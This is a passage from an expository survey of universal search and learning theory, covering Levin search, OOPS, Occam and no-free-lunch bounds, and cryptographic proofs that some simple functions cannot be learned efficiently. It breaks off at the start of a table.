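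Under further conditions, Silva shows that the number of bits of structure built into the search, plus the logarithm of the number of candidates still to be scored, must be at least about the length of the shortest program for the sequence. Each bit of built-in structure can therefore at most halve the number of candidates to score. If nothing is built in, the bound comes close to Levin's factor of 2^l. The conditions are demanding, since they require that the score reveal only whether a candidate reproduces the whole sequence and that only one program reproduce it.

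Methods that look at the data directly can escape this bound. In one of Silva's examples, the program contains a hidden binary number of k digits. A search that uses only scores needs about 2^(k−1) attempts on average, but a method that reads the first term of the output can compute the number with a few arithmetic operations per digit. Silva also proves that such shortcuts can't work everywhere if one-way functions exist. In that case, every polynomial-time method fails on almost all sequences in some family, even though those sequences have short, fast programs.

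### The need for a quick check

Factoring suits Levin search because multiplying the proposed factors shows almost at once whether they are wrong. For a solver of l bits, the search multiplies both running time and checking time by 2^l, so a slow check makes the search much longer. If the search must test a correct 40-bit solver for an hour before accepting it, the bound rises from 18 minutes to 2^40 hours, or about 125 million years.

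There is no quick way to check whether a program is generally intelligent. By the human standard, it should be able to learn a new job, and testing that may take weeks. Legg and Hutter's measure is even less practical as a test, because no algorithm can compute its weights. Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, remarks that evaluating a robot's behaviour may take the robot's entire lifetime. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) points out that Levin's search assumes a fast way of verifying candidates, and adapts it to tasks involving chance, where the search has to test a candidate repeatedly because a single success proves little.

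Suppose we instead used a short exam of 50 yes-or-no questions. A program that just prints the 50 correct answers needs little more than 50 bits, so the search would reach it long before a 100-bit program that could work out the answers. To exclude such programs, we need an exam whose answers contain more information than the program we hope to find. With 1,000 questions, no 100-bit program could store an arbitrary list of the answers. Most bad candidates would fail within the first few questions, so the average test could still be short.

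An exam of this kind is a reasonable way to search for a program with a particular skill. For number sequences, Silva requires a program to be shorter than the data it has seen and to predict terms held back from it. These requirements are quick to check and hard to meet by accident. But general intelligence includes carrying out long projects and coping with situations the examiner didn't foresee. A program can pass any fixed exam without being able to do either, and the search will return the first program it finds that passes.

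### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search can't be used on every precisely stated problem, because for some, checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The textbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster one takes steps proportional to n^2.81. Hutter's algorithm starts from any correct program for the problem, however slow, and searches for proofs that other programs give the same results faster.

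It runs three processes side by side:

- The first takes 10 per cent of the computing time. It lists all possible proofs in a formal system and picks out those showing that some program p always gives the same output as the original, within a time bound t(x) on each input x.
- The second also takes 10 per cent. It works out the value of each time bound for the input at hand, dividing its time among the bounds as Levin search does.
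- The third takes the remaining 80 per cent. It runs whichever program currently has the lowest bound, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, and changes to a better program between runs if one has turned up.

For any program p that has such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to compute t(x)) + c,

where c and d depend on p but not on x. The 5 arises because the repeated doubling can cost up to four times the bound, and this process gets only four fifths of the computer. In the example, the user could supply the textbook method and, for large enough tables, get results in at most about five times the cleverer method's time bound. The same would hold for a still faster method that nobody had discovered, provided that it had a proof.

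The exponential factor is now in c and d. The constant d is 40 · 2^(length of p + length of the program for t), and c is 40 · 2^(length of the proof + 1), multiplied by a term that grows as the square of the proof's length. Even a 1,000-bit proof makes c at least about 10^303, and Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous". His algorithm adds c to its running time once for each input, whatever the input's size, so c becomes negligible for sufficiently large inputs, but no input that people will ever use is that large.

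Hutter's method replaces the quick check with a formal specification and a proof. That is often reasonable for mathematical problems, where people who invent algorithms usually prove that they work. It gets us no closer to general intelligence, because we have no formal specification of it. Hutter says the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems.

### Shortening programs by learning

Solomonoff saw Levin's search as a way to build a machine that improves with experience. *LevinSearch79* (Solomonoff, 1979) proposes trying candidates in order of their probability divided by the time they take to create and test. If the right candidate has prior probability p and takes time T, the search takes at most about T/p. Levin's bound is the special case in which p is 2^(−l). The probabilities can come from any source, including what worked on earlier problems.

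Suppose a 100-bit solution consists of four routines of 25 bits each. A learner that already has a library of 1,024 useful routines can name any of them in ten bits, so it can write the solution in 40 bits, ignoring the few needed to join the routines together. This makes the search 2^60 times shorter, or about 10^18 times. On the computer above, the time falls from 4 × 10^13 years to 18 minutes. Building the library need not add much time, because finding the 1,024 routines one at a time takes about 2^35 trials in all, compared with 2^40 for the search that combines them.

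But each routine needs its own checkable task, because without one the search has no test for whether a program is useful. Solomonoff therefore planned to teach the machine through a sequence of problems in which each new solution needed only about ten bits beyond the previous ones. Ten extra bits make the search take about 1,000 times as long, and Solomonoff estimated that a speed-up of this size equalled thirty years of progress in hardware. The notes list the design of such a sequence among the major unsolved problems.

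Learning also can't shorten the description of every program. There are only 2^40 strings of 40 bits, so at most one in 2^60 of the 100-bit programs can have a 40-bit description. Experience helps only when new problems resemble old ones. Schmidhuber accepts that two programs picked at random almost never have anything in common, but argues that the problems people care about are not random and that teachers deliberately set tasks with related solutions. This seems right about most human problems, but it means the speed-up depends on the world and the teacher as much as on the search.

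### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Schmidhuber turned these ideas into a working program, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS. It works through a list of tasks and permanently stores every successful program. On each new task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one. It only has to test these on the new task, because they still solve all the earlier ones. It spends the other half on new programs. Any candidate can run, copy or edit the stored programs. The first part of a candidate can also change the probabilities of the instructions that come after it, so OOPS can discover better ways of searching.

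OOPS takes at most about eight times as long as an ideal search that gives each candidate program exactly the time its probability warrants. Dividing the time into halves, doubling the time limit, and undoing the changes that failed programs make to the computer's memory each contribute a factor of two to this bound.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. Searching through sequences of moves is hopeless at that size, and planning programs of the time tended to fail beyond 15 disks. But a few lines of code can generate the moves, because a program can solve the puzzle for n disks by using the solution for n − 1 disks twice.

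OOPS started with 71 instructions, and after a week on a personal computer it had not solved the Towers of Hanoi for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then added two instructions and first gave it 30 easier tasks: writing n ones followed by n twos, for n from 1 to 30. For the first five tasks, it kept patching an increasingly clumsy program. On the sixth, it found a five-instruction program that called itself and worked for every n. Solving all 30 tasks took about 0.3 days.

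OOPS then returned to the Towers of Hanoi, and about three days into the experiment it found a ten-instruction program that solved the puzzle for any number of disks. After about four days in total, it had tested some 94 billion program prefixes and solved all the cases up to 30 disks.

The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probabilities of the instructions used in the earlier solution, and the other seven solve the puzzle. The whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^(−11). Without this boost, the seven instructions that solve the puzzle would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^(−14). Schmidhuber concludes that the easier tasks sped up the search by "a factor of 1000 or so", cutting it from several years to a few days. This estimate comes from the probabilities, since nobody ran the slower search to its end.

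Schmidhuber acknowledges that he gave OOPS a lot of help. The language included an instruction for moving a disk and two for exchanging the roles of the pegs, and he raised the probabilities of several instructions in advance. If the language had contained only the seven instructions needed, OOPS could have solved the ten-disk puzzle within an hour without any training. He also chose the easier tasks, since OOPS doesn't invent its own, and a badly chosen sequence can take longer than the final task alone. The experiment is good evidence that reusing solutions works as the arithmetic implies, but a 1,000-fold gain amounts to only about ten bits.

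### Learned probabilities in tree search

Later methods get their probabilities from neural networks, which can learn from far more examples than OOPS had. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) introduced Levin tree search for problems solved by a sequence of moves. A policy, usually a trained network, gives a probability for each possible next move. The search always extends the partial solution with the lowest d/π, where d is the number of moves so far and π is the product of their probabilities. The number of partial solutions it extends before finding a complete solution is at most about that solution's d/π.

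For a solution of 20 moves, the bound is 20 × 2^20, or about 21 million, if the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.5. The bound falls to about 165 if that probability is 0.9. Small improvements at every step therefore reduce the bound as much as removing many bits from a program.

In the 2018 experiments, Levin tree search solved most of a set of computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. It examined far fewer positions than a leading planning program of the time and found considerably shorter solutions. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) minimises the bound itself in training, and cites a proof that for any policy there are sets of problems on which no algorithm can do much better. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the method to language models, treating each reasoning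 step as a move and the model's own probabilities as the policy.

### Learning as a saving of time

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, build a general theory on this idea. They consider only tasks whose solutions can be checked, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. A universal search will eventually solve any such task that has a solution, even if it has learned nothing beforehand, so learning can only save time and can't improve the search's accuracy in the long run.

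They measure the difficulty of a solution by its length in steps divided by its probability under the model. If training data D raise the probability of a solution h, the search speeds up by the same ratio. In logarithms to base 2,

log(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | D),

where ℓ(h) is the number of bits the model needs to describe h before training, and ℓ(h | D) is the number it needs afterwards. The right-hand side is the amount of information that the data give the model about the solution. A hint in a prompt works in the same way, and ten bits of relevant information can make the search about 1,000 times faster. As Achille and Soatto say, the equation follows easily from the definitions. It states how much information a given speed-up requires, but not how to extract that information from data or what the training will cost.

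If past and future tasks come independently from the same random source, the model can learn only about that source from past solutions, so the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the length of the shortest program describing the source. If solutions came from Solomonoff's prior, there would be almost nothing to learn, because that prior has a very short description. Reusable knowledge consists of particular facts and methods that keep coming up, and a world with a very short description has few of them, even though a preference for simple explanations is supposed to help learning. Achille and Soatto argue that the real world is richer, citing evidence that the information shared by two long stretches of human text keeps growing as the stretches get longer.

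Achille and Soatto also warn against what they call savants. If a developer rewards a model only for correct answers and lets it use unlimited time, the model needs to learn only how to run a universal search. In chess, for instance, it could choose the best move by working through every possible continuation. If a task takes L steps without learning and the model has a budget of T steps, it needs only log(L/T) bits of information from its training, and this amount falls to zero as the budget grows. They conclude that plots of accuracy against model size can be misleading, and that we should judge intelligence by success per unit of time or computing. They propose subtracting a penalty for time from the reward in training, and note that many developers of reasoning models already do something similar to save money.

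The argument is a good reason to report how much computation a model uses alongside its test scores. It is less worrying as a forecast, at least for hard tasks. To find the 100-bit solver that needs a million steps, a model given a full day on a computer that performs 10^15 steps a second would still have to learn about 54 bits. On a computer a thousand times faster, it would have to learn about 44. A model could behave like a savant on small puzzles, where brute force is feasible, but it could not finish a task like this one in time without learning. Achille and Soatto support the warning with a theoretical curve, not an experiment on trained models.

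## Learning from examples by trying every hypothesis

Levin search needs a quick way to check each candidate program. When the task is to learn a rule from labelled examples, the search can run each candidate on the example inputs and compare its outputs with the labels. But the rule also has to be right about inputs outside the sample, and among 10^301 candidates, a wrong one might fit the sample by luck. A short calculation gives the number of examples that makes this unlikely.

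### The Occam bound

Suppose the true rule belongs to a finite class H, and call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad hypothesis gives the right label for a random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore fits m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is less than

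|H| · e^(−εm).

This is no more than δ once

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis that fits the sample has an error of at most ε, so the search can return the first one it finds. This is the Occam bound, which gave the earlier sample sizes for learning ANDs.

There are about 2 × 10^301 programs of up to 1,000 bits, and the natural logarithm of that number is only 694. For an error of 1 per cent and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the bound is (694 + 14)/0.01, or about 71,000 examples. A given program with an error above 1 per cent has a chance of less than 5 × 10^(−308) of fitting them all, so the chance that any such program does is still at most about one in a million. Each extra bit of program length adds about 69 examples but doubles the number of programs to try.

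The search doesn't need to know the length of the program in advance. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the bound for a search that tries shorter programs first. The proof divides the allowed probability of failure, δ, among the possible lengths and gives longer programs a smaller share. For a 1,000-bit program, this raises the number of examples needed only from about 71,000 to 72,000.

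The number of examples depends on the length of the program, not on how long it runs. A short program can run for a long time, for example when it tests whether a large number is prime by trying every possible divisor. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) compares this with learning a circuit or neural network large enough to carry out the whole computation, where the bound on examples grows with the running time. It describes learning from a number of examples proportional to program length as "the universality dream in machine learning", but says there is no hope of training such a learner in a reasonable time.

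Singhal and colleagues replaced the enumeration with a language model that proposed programs, and kept the program that made the fewest mistakes on held-out examples. With 200 labelled examples, this method often recovered the exact rule, including a test for prime numbers. So a small sample can be enough in practice if something else narrows the search. The language model's training data probably included a good deal about prime numbers, since the selected program used the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method. The experiment is weaker evidence that the method can find rules unlike any in that data.

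### No free lunch

The Occam bound is useful only if the class is small enough. There are about a million 20-bit inputs, and 2^1,048,576 ways to label them all. For the class of all these labellings, the bound for 1 per cent error is about 73 million examples, or about 70 times the number of inputs.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a better proof wouldn't help. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives a small example. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 2.9 × 10^20 functions fit these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them return each possible value for 0. If all functions are equally likely, the observations therefore give no information about the value at 0.

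The same counting applies to any learner. If we average over every possible labelling with two labels, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen inputs right. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved versions of this in the 1990s. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out how strange it is to assume that all labellings are equally likely. Under that assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky would be just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

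Another no-free-lunch theorem is about individual tasks rather than an average. Every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly, although a different learner would do perfectly.

Choosing a small class doesn't solve the problem on its own. In the example with 19 numbers, the linear functions form a class of 361, and one of them, f(x) = x, fits the observations. But the functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b also form a class of 361, if we count in remainders after division by 19, and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits just as well. For the input 0, however, the linear function returns 0 and the cubic returns 9. The two classes are the same size, so the Occam bound gives no reason to prefer either. The bound reduces the risk of accepting a rule that fits the sample by luck, but someone still has to choose a class that contains a good rule.

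A learner also cannot get its first preference among hypotheses from experience alone. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* illustrates this with an imaginary population in which each creature computes a random function on the 19 numbers. Each day the creatures are given one number, and those that return the wrong answer die. If the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three. But if the fourth day's number is new, only one survivor in 19 will get it right, which is no better than chance. Selection leads to general ability only if the starting population already favours some functions over others.

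### Why a preference for short programs helps

A no-free-lunch average counts every function equally, and almost all functions have no description much shorter than a full table of their values. Nearly all of the average therefore comes from functions whose labels look like coin tosses, which nobody expects to predict.

A learner that prefers short programs can do well on the few functions that have them. The theorem implies that it must do worse than chance on other functions to compensate, but it can spread this loss over an enormous number of patternless ones.

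Whether that trade-off is a good one depends on which functions occur in the world. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and various tables. The labels compressed far too well to be random. The researchers also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into pictures, and networks designed for images generalised provably well on them. This is good evidence that real problems share structure, but much weaker evidence that the structure fits into a program short enough for a blind search to find.

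Lattimore and Hutter prove that a learner can beat chance on average if problems come from Solomonoff's prior, but they call their theorem "extremely weak". The learner in the proof gains only from the possibility that every label is the same. They also show that a preference for simple rules can fail when the sample is unrepresentative. For example, if each of the 16 four-bit inputs is labeled with its first bit, a learner that sees only the eight inputs starting with 0 will find that "always 0" is the simplest rule that fits, and will get the other eight wrong. A random sample would very probably have prevented this.

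The preference for short programs remains an assumption. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that any prior can count as a preference for short descriptions, because we can design a code that gives short codewords to whatever the prior favours. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) accordingly treats the choice of language as part of the learner's bias. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that when learners weight their hypotheses instead of excluding some, their guarantees still hold only relative to the chosen weights.

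The no-free-lunch theorem applies to every learner, including people, regardless of running time, so it is not a special objection to brute-force search. It rules out a learner that can learn every function, but the strong form of the question is only about learnable tasks.

### Running every learning algorithm at once

Levin's method of sharing time among programs also works for learning algorithms. Goldreich and Ron (1997) observed in *A Universal Learning Algorithm* that a single learner can match the best learning algorithm for each class of rules, to within a constant factor in the resources used. It runs all learning algorithms in parallel and tests the rules they produce on fresh examples, so it doesn't need to know in advance which algorithms are good.

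A learning algorithm can be much shorter than the rules it learns. A typical AND of conditions on 1,000 input bits takes about 1,585 bits to specify, while the striking-out method that learns all such rules is a program of a few lines. The constant factor is still exponential, as in Levin search, but the exponent now depends on the length of the learning algorithm. For the weak form of the question, this means that if a program as capable as a person would be long mainly because of everything it knew, we could search for a shorter program that could learn all this. Testing each candidate would take longer, though, because it would need time to learn.

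The published version of the paper also claimed that the universal learner was optimal in running time and number of examples at once. In October 2008, Goldreich and Ron corrected this on the paper's web page because David Soloveichik had shown that no such result was possible. Their proof covered only running time, and they seem to have added the stronger claim late, "without careful examination of the details".

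### No limit on the number of examples

Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, considers a learner that must be able to learn any rule a computer can calculate, however long or slow the program. The learner can't fix its sample size in advance, so it asks for examples as it goes along. It runs all candidate programs in parallel and accepts the first to pass its test. The i-th candidate on the list passes if it gets the first

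(2 ln i + ln(1/δ) + 0.5)/ε

examples right, in round figures. Later candidates face longer tests, which keeps the total chance of accepting a bad one below δ even though the list never ends. The true rule is somewhere on the list, so the learner always stops eventually.

Yet for some rules there is no limit on how many examples the learner might request. The true rule may come early on the list but run very slowly. The learner can't wait for it to finish, because it can't tell a slow program from one that will never stop. Meanwhile, it tests later candidates, which require more examples.

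Soloveichik proves that every computable learner has this problem. Like Putnam's diagonal argument, the proof constructs a rule that simulates the learner. The rule has a separate group of inputs for each number m. It computes how the learner would respond to every possible labelling of the group and uses the labelling most likely to make the learner request more than m examples. If ε and δ are both 1 per cent and the group is large enough, the learner will request more than m examples with a probability close to 96 per cent. A learner designed for that rule alone would need no examples, so no universal learner can match the best sample size for every class.

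The difficulty comes from computability rather than statistics. If the learner could tell which programs stop, the rule's position on the list would limit the number of examples needed. A time limit on each candidate also removes the difficulty, because the learner can discard any program that exceeds it. The result therefore matters less for practical program search. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* remarks that programs with unlimited running times are useless as predictors anyway.

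### Optimal scaling with very large samples

A universal learner can still make nearly the best possible use of data in the long run. *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (Nakkiran, 2021) describes a simple one. Given n examples, the learner takes the first log n programs on a list of all programs and treats each as a learning algorithm. It runs each one on 99 per cent of the examples, up to a time limit, and uses the other 1 per cent to estimate the error of the resulting rule. It then returns the rule with the lowest estimated error.

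Suppose another algorithm with the same time limit has an error that falls in proportion to n^(−α), where α is less than one half. Once n is large enough, the universal learner's error falls at least as fast, and its running time is longer only by a factor that grows like a power of log n. Nakkiran points out that the list eventually includes GPT-3 with its trained weights and every non-quantum learning method that anyone will ever discover.

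But n has to be very large, because the learner doesn't try the k-th program on the list until n exceeds e^k. With a trillion examples, it tries only 27 programs, none longer than four bits. A ten-bit program is roughly the thousandth on the list, so reaching it takes about 10^434 examples. Nakkiran's learner avoids the exponential running time of Levin search by trying very few programs, but it needs a huge amount of data instead. Nakkiran accepts that the learner is "not at all practical" and offers it partly as a warning about guarantees that hold only for large enough samples.

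The guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. For every sample size, the universal learner does badly on some task, but for any particular task and rival algorithm, it catches up with the rival at some sample size.

### The form of the hypothesis

A learner doesn't have to try every hypothesis if the class has a shortcut, as the class of ANDs does. Whether a shortcut exists can depend on the form the learner's answer must take.

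A three-term DNF formula is an OR of three ANDs, such as "bits 1 and 2 are both 1, or bit 3 is 0, or bits 4 and 5 are both 1". Finding one that fits a sample is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Servedio explains the proof, which starts from an NP-complete problem called graph 3-colouring. The task is to colour a network of points joined by lines, using three colours, so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

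The proof turns the network into a sample whose inputs have one bit for each point:

- For each point, there is an example with label 1. It has a 0 at that point and 1s everywhere else.
- For each line, there is an example with label 0. It has 0s at the two ends of the line and 1s everywhere else.

If the network has a valid colouring, some three-term formula fits the sample. The formula has one AND for each colour, which requires a 1 at every point that is not that colour. The example for a red point satisfies the red AND, because its only 0 is at a red point. The example for a line satisfies none of the three ANDs, because its 0s are at the line's two ends, which have different colours, and each AND requires a 1 at at least one of them.

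Conversely, any formula that fits the sample gives a valid colouring, in which each point gets the colour of an AND that its example satisfies. If two joined points had the same colour, their shared AND would be true when the first point's bit is 0 and the second's is 1, and also when these values are swapped, so it couldn't include a condition on either bit. It would then also be true of the example for the line between them. That example has label 0, so the formula wouldn't fit the sample.

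When three points are all joined to one another, the formula "at least two of the three bits are 1" fits, and the puzzle has a solution. Four such points have no valid colouring, so no formula fits.

A fast learner that always answered with a three-term formula could therefore solve the colouring puzzle. We would give it random examples from this sample and set ε so low that a single mistake would push its error above ε. Since the learner uses random examples, no such learner exists if NP ≠ RP, a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. RP covers certain problems that a computer can solve quickly with the help of random choices. Servedio cites a proof that, under the same assumption, even a fast learner allowed to answer with up to 100 terms cannot guarantee 51 per cent accuracy on two-term rules.

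Yet the same rules are easy to learn when the learner may write its answer in another form. In logic, "(A and B) or C" is equivalent to "(A or C) and (B or C)". Repeating this step turns any three-term formula into an AND of many ORs, each with at most three conditions. With 100 input bits, there are about 1.3 million such ORs. The striking-out method can treat each one as a single condition and still run in polynomial time.

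The easier form may need much more data. For 5 per cent error and 99 per cent confidence, the Occam bound is about 6,700 examples for a learner that can find a three-term formula that fits. The bound for the fast method is about 18 million, because it chooses from a far larger class.

A search over programs allows almost any form of hypothesis, so this kind of hardness doesn't rule out learning quickly from examples. But it suggests that looking for the shortest program that fits the examples may be harder than the learning task requires. A proof that rules out fast learning altogether has to cover every form of hypothesis, and most such proofs rely on cryptography.

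### Trading data for time

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, prove that if NP ≠ RP, then for some classes of rules a learner must choose between saving data and saving time, whatever form its answer takes. They build their rules from SAT, the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that make a logical formula true. Each rule has its own SAT formula, and each input consists of a formula and a position. The label is 0 unless the input contains the rule's own formula, in which case the label is the bit at that position in an encoded version of the formula's first solution. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so anyone who has most of the bits can quickly recover the rest.

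A learner with unlimited time needs only a constant number of examples. Any example with label 1 reveals the formula, and the learner can then find the first solution by trying all 2^n possibilities. A learner with a number of examples proportional to n can skip this search, because the labels already contain most of the encoded solution and decoding it is fast.

A learner that was fast and used very few examples would let us solve SAT quickly. To solve a formula, we could make up m examples about it, guess their labels, run the learner, decode a solution from the rule it returns, and check whether the solution works. There are 2^m ways to guess the labels, and one of them is correct. If m is about log n, we can try them all in polynomial time. So if NP ≠ RP, no polynomial-time learner can learn from so few examples.

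A stronger but common assumption is that SAT takes exponential time even for algorithms that make random choices. If so, learning takes exponential time when the number of examples is below some fraction of n, but is easy with a constant multiple of that number.

Earlier proofs of such trade-offs relied on cryptography or on other assumptions about typical instances. Blanc and colleagues need only the worst-case assumption that RP ≠ NP. Leonard Pitt and Valiant had shown in the 1980s that if RP = NP, learners can be fast and use close to the minimum amount of data for almost all the classes that theorists commonly study. The new theorem shows that this fails for some class if RP ≠ NP, so the two results together give an exact equivalence.

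These rules are artificial, but they show how a large sample can spare the learner a search that a small sample would require. The extra examples help because their labels contain parts of a solution that the learner would otherwise have to compute. Worked answers to hard problems probably help people in a similar way. Extra data that reveals no part of the solution would not have this effect.

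## Cryptographic proofs that some simple functions cannot be learned efficiently

The colouring proof rules out fast learners only if they must answer with a three-term formula. Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper on PAC learning already contained an argument that applies to every form of answer. A cipher is secure only if an eavesdropper can't learn it from examples, so if secure ciphers exist, there are rules with short, fast programs that no efficient learner can learn.

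### Turning a learner into a code-breaker

Valiant's argument uses pseudorandom functions, which Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had just developed. A family of these contains one function for each secret key of n bits. Each function takes n input bits, gives one output bit, and has a circuit of polynomial size. A tester who doesn't know the key may choose inputs and see the outputs. The family is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time test of this kind can do noticeably better than guessing at distinguishing a function with a random key from a truly random function, whose outputs are independent coin tosses.

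One construction begins with a generator that turns a short random string into a random-looking string twice as long. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. To compute the function, we apply the generator to a short random key and keep the left half of the result if the first input bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. We repeat this step on the half we just kept, using the next input bit each time, until we reach the end of the input. The output is the first bit of the final string. A 128-bit input takes only 128 rounds, but there are 2^128 possible sequences of left and right choices.

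Now suppose an efficient learner could learn every function in the family. Servedio explains how it would give us a test that the definition forbids. With some convenient numbers, the test runs as follows:

1. Run the learner on the unknown function, supplying the examples it asks for.
2. Try the rule it returns on 100 new random inputs.
3. If the rule gets at least 75 of them right, conclude that the function has a key. Otherwise, conclude that it is random.

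If the function has a key and the learner reaches 99 per cent accuracy, its rule will almost certainly pass the test. If the function is random, the examples don't help the learner with new inputs. After a million examples, the chance that a new 128-bit input repeats one of them is about 3 × 10^(−33). The label of any other input is a coin toss independent of the examples, so the rule gets about half of the new inputs right and passes fewer than four times in a million. The test therefore tells the two cases apart, which contradicts the assumption that the family is pseudorandom, so no such learner can exist.

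The argument also rules out much weaker learners. With 200,000 new inputs instead of 100, the test could distinguish an accuracy of 51 per cent from guessing. Membership queries, in which the learner asks for the correct label of an input it has chosen, don't help. The tester can answer them because the definition lets it choose inputs too. The result holds for typical keys, even when the inputs are uniformly random. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every circuit of polynomial size.

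The obstacle is computing time, not a lack of data. For a family with 128-bit keys, the Occam bound for 1 per cent error and 99 per cent confidence is about 9,300 examples. An exhaustive search could try every key on those examples and keep one that fits. At 10^15 keys a second, it might take about 10^16 years, although the key is no longer than 16 characters of text.

This is the main result against the strong form of the question. However, it rules out only polynomial-time methods, so slower methods could still be far faster than trying every key. Ruling those out requires a stronger assumption about the cipher.

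AES, a widely used cipher, seems hard to learn even though it scrambles each block of data by repeating much the same simple procedure for ten rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) lists the best known attacks on shortened versions. Breaking five rounds takes about 2^16 (65,536) steps, and breaking six takes about 2^40. Seven rounds take about 2^99 steps and 2^97 examples, which is infeasible in practice. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, and a theorem about polynomial time doesn't apply to a cipher of fixed size. But decades of failed attacks are decent evidence that nobody can learn AES from examples.

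### Decryption as a learning problem

A cipher built from a pseudorandom function requires both sides to share a key. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret can decrypt it. Michael Kearns and Valiant noticed that this lets an attacker make training data. The attacker encrypts made-up messages, and each ciphertext paired with its message is a correctly labelled example of decryption. An efficient learner would use these examples to produce a rule that decrypts other people's messages.

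One of the ciphers they used is RSA. In a small example, the public key is N = 55, the product of the secret primes 5 and 11. To encrypt a message x, we divide x³ by 55 and keep the remainder. The messages 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 become 8, 27, 9, 51 and 13.

To decrypt a ciphertext y, we calculate y^27 and again keep the remainder. Finding the exponent 27 requires knowing the primes 5 and 11. If x has no factor in common with 55, then x^40 leaves a remainder of 1, where 40 is (5 − 1) × (11 − 1). Since 3 × 27 = 81 = 2 × 40 + 1, cubing x and then raising the result to the 27th power gives back x.

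For the ciphertext 8, repeated squaring gives remainders of 9 for 8², 26 for 8⁴, 16 for 8⁸ and 36 for 8^16. Because 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, we multiply 8 × 9 × 16 × 36 to get 41,472. Dividing this by 55 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

PAC learning is about yes-or-no rules, so the task is to predict one bit of the message, such as whether it is odd. With 1 for odd and 0 for even, the labels for the ciphertexts 8, 27, 9, 51 and 13 are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. An attacker could learn a separate rule for each bit. If messages have 2,048 bits and each rule is wrong on at most one ciphertext in 20,480, the rules together recover at least nine messages in ten. The attacker's practice data is also realistic because different messages have different ciphertexts, so random messages give random ciphertexts.

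Small numbers such as 55 are easy to factor, so Kearns and Valiant use large random primes of a suitable kind. They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the cube root of a random ciphertext, modulo the product of the primes, with more than a tiny chance of success. If that is true, no efficient learner exists for these decryption rules, whatever form its answers take.

The argument in this form doesn't cover membership queries, because a learner might ask for the decryption of a particular ciphertext and the attacker couldn't answer. Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov later extended several of the results to membership queries by using ciphers that should remain secure even if the attacker can obtain decryptions of ciphertexts of its choice.

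### Moving the work into the input

Repeated squaring has to be done in sequence, because each square depends on the one before it. A 2,048-bit exponent needs about 2,000 squarings. Kearns and Valiant took the squarings out of the rule and still proved that the rule is hard to learn.

They gave the learner a longer input, which in the example would be the list 8, 9, 26, 16, 36 instead of 8 alone. The rule then only has to multiply the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers and find the remainder after dividing by 55. The extra numbers can't make learning easier, because anyone who knows 8 and 55 can calculate them. An efficient learner for the new task would therefore give us one for the old task. Servedio quotes Angluin, who called the work of calculating these numbers "computationally onerous but cryptographically irrelevant".

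Paul Beame, Stephen Cook and James Hoover had shown that a circuit can do the remaining multiplication with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Logical formulas of polynomial size can compute everything that such circuits can, so under the cube-root assumption, even formulas cannot be learned efficiently.

Kearns and Valiant also extended the result to finite automata. An automaton reads its input once, one symbol at a time, and stores only its current state, which is one of a limited number. Here the longer input consists of many copies of the original, so the automaton can in effect reread it. The learner could have made the copies itself, so they add no information.

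Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can find an automaton efficiently if it can make membership queries, which let it choose some of its inputs. The hardness result for automata therefore applies only to learners that cannot choose any of their examples.

### How simple the hard rules can be

Later proofs apply to even simpler rules but usually rely on a different assumption. The table lists some of the main results in Servedio's survey. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and a Blum integer is a product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

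| Rules with no polynomial-time learner | Assumption | Learners covered |
|---|---|---|
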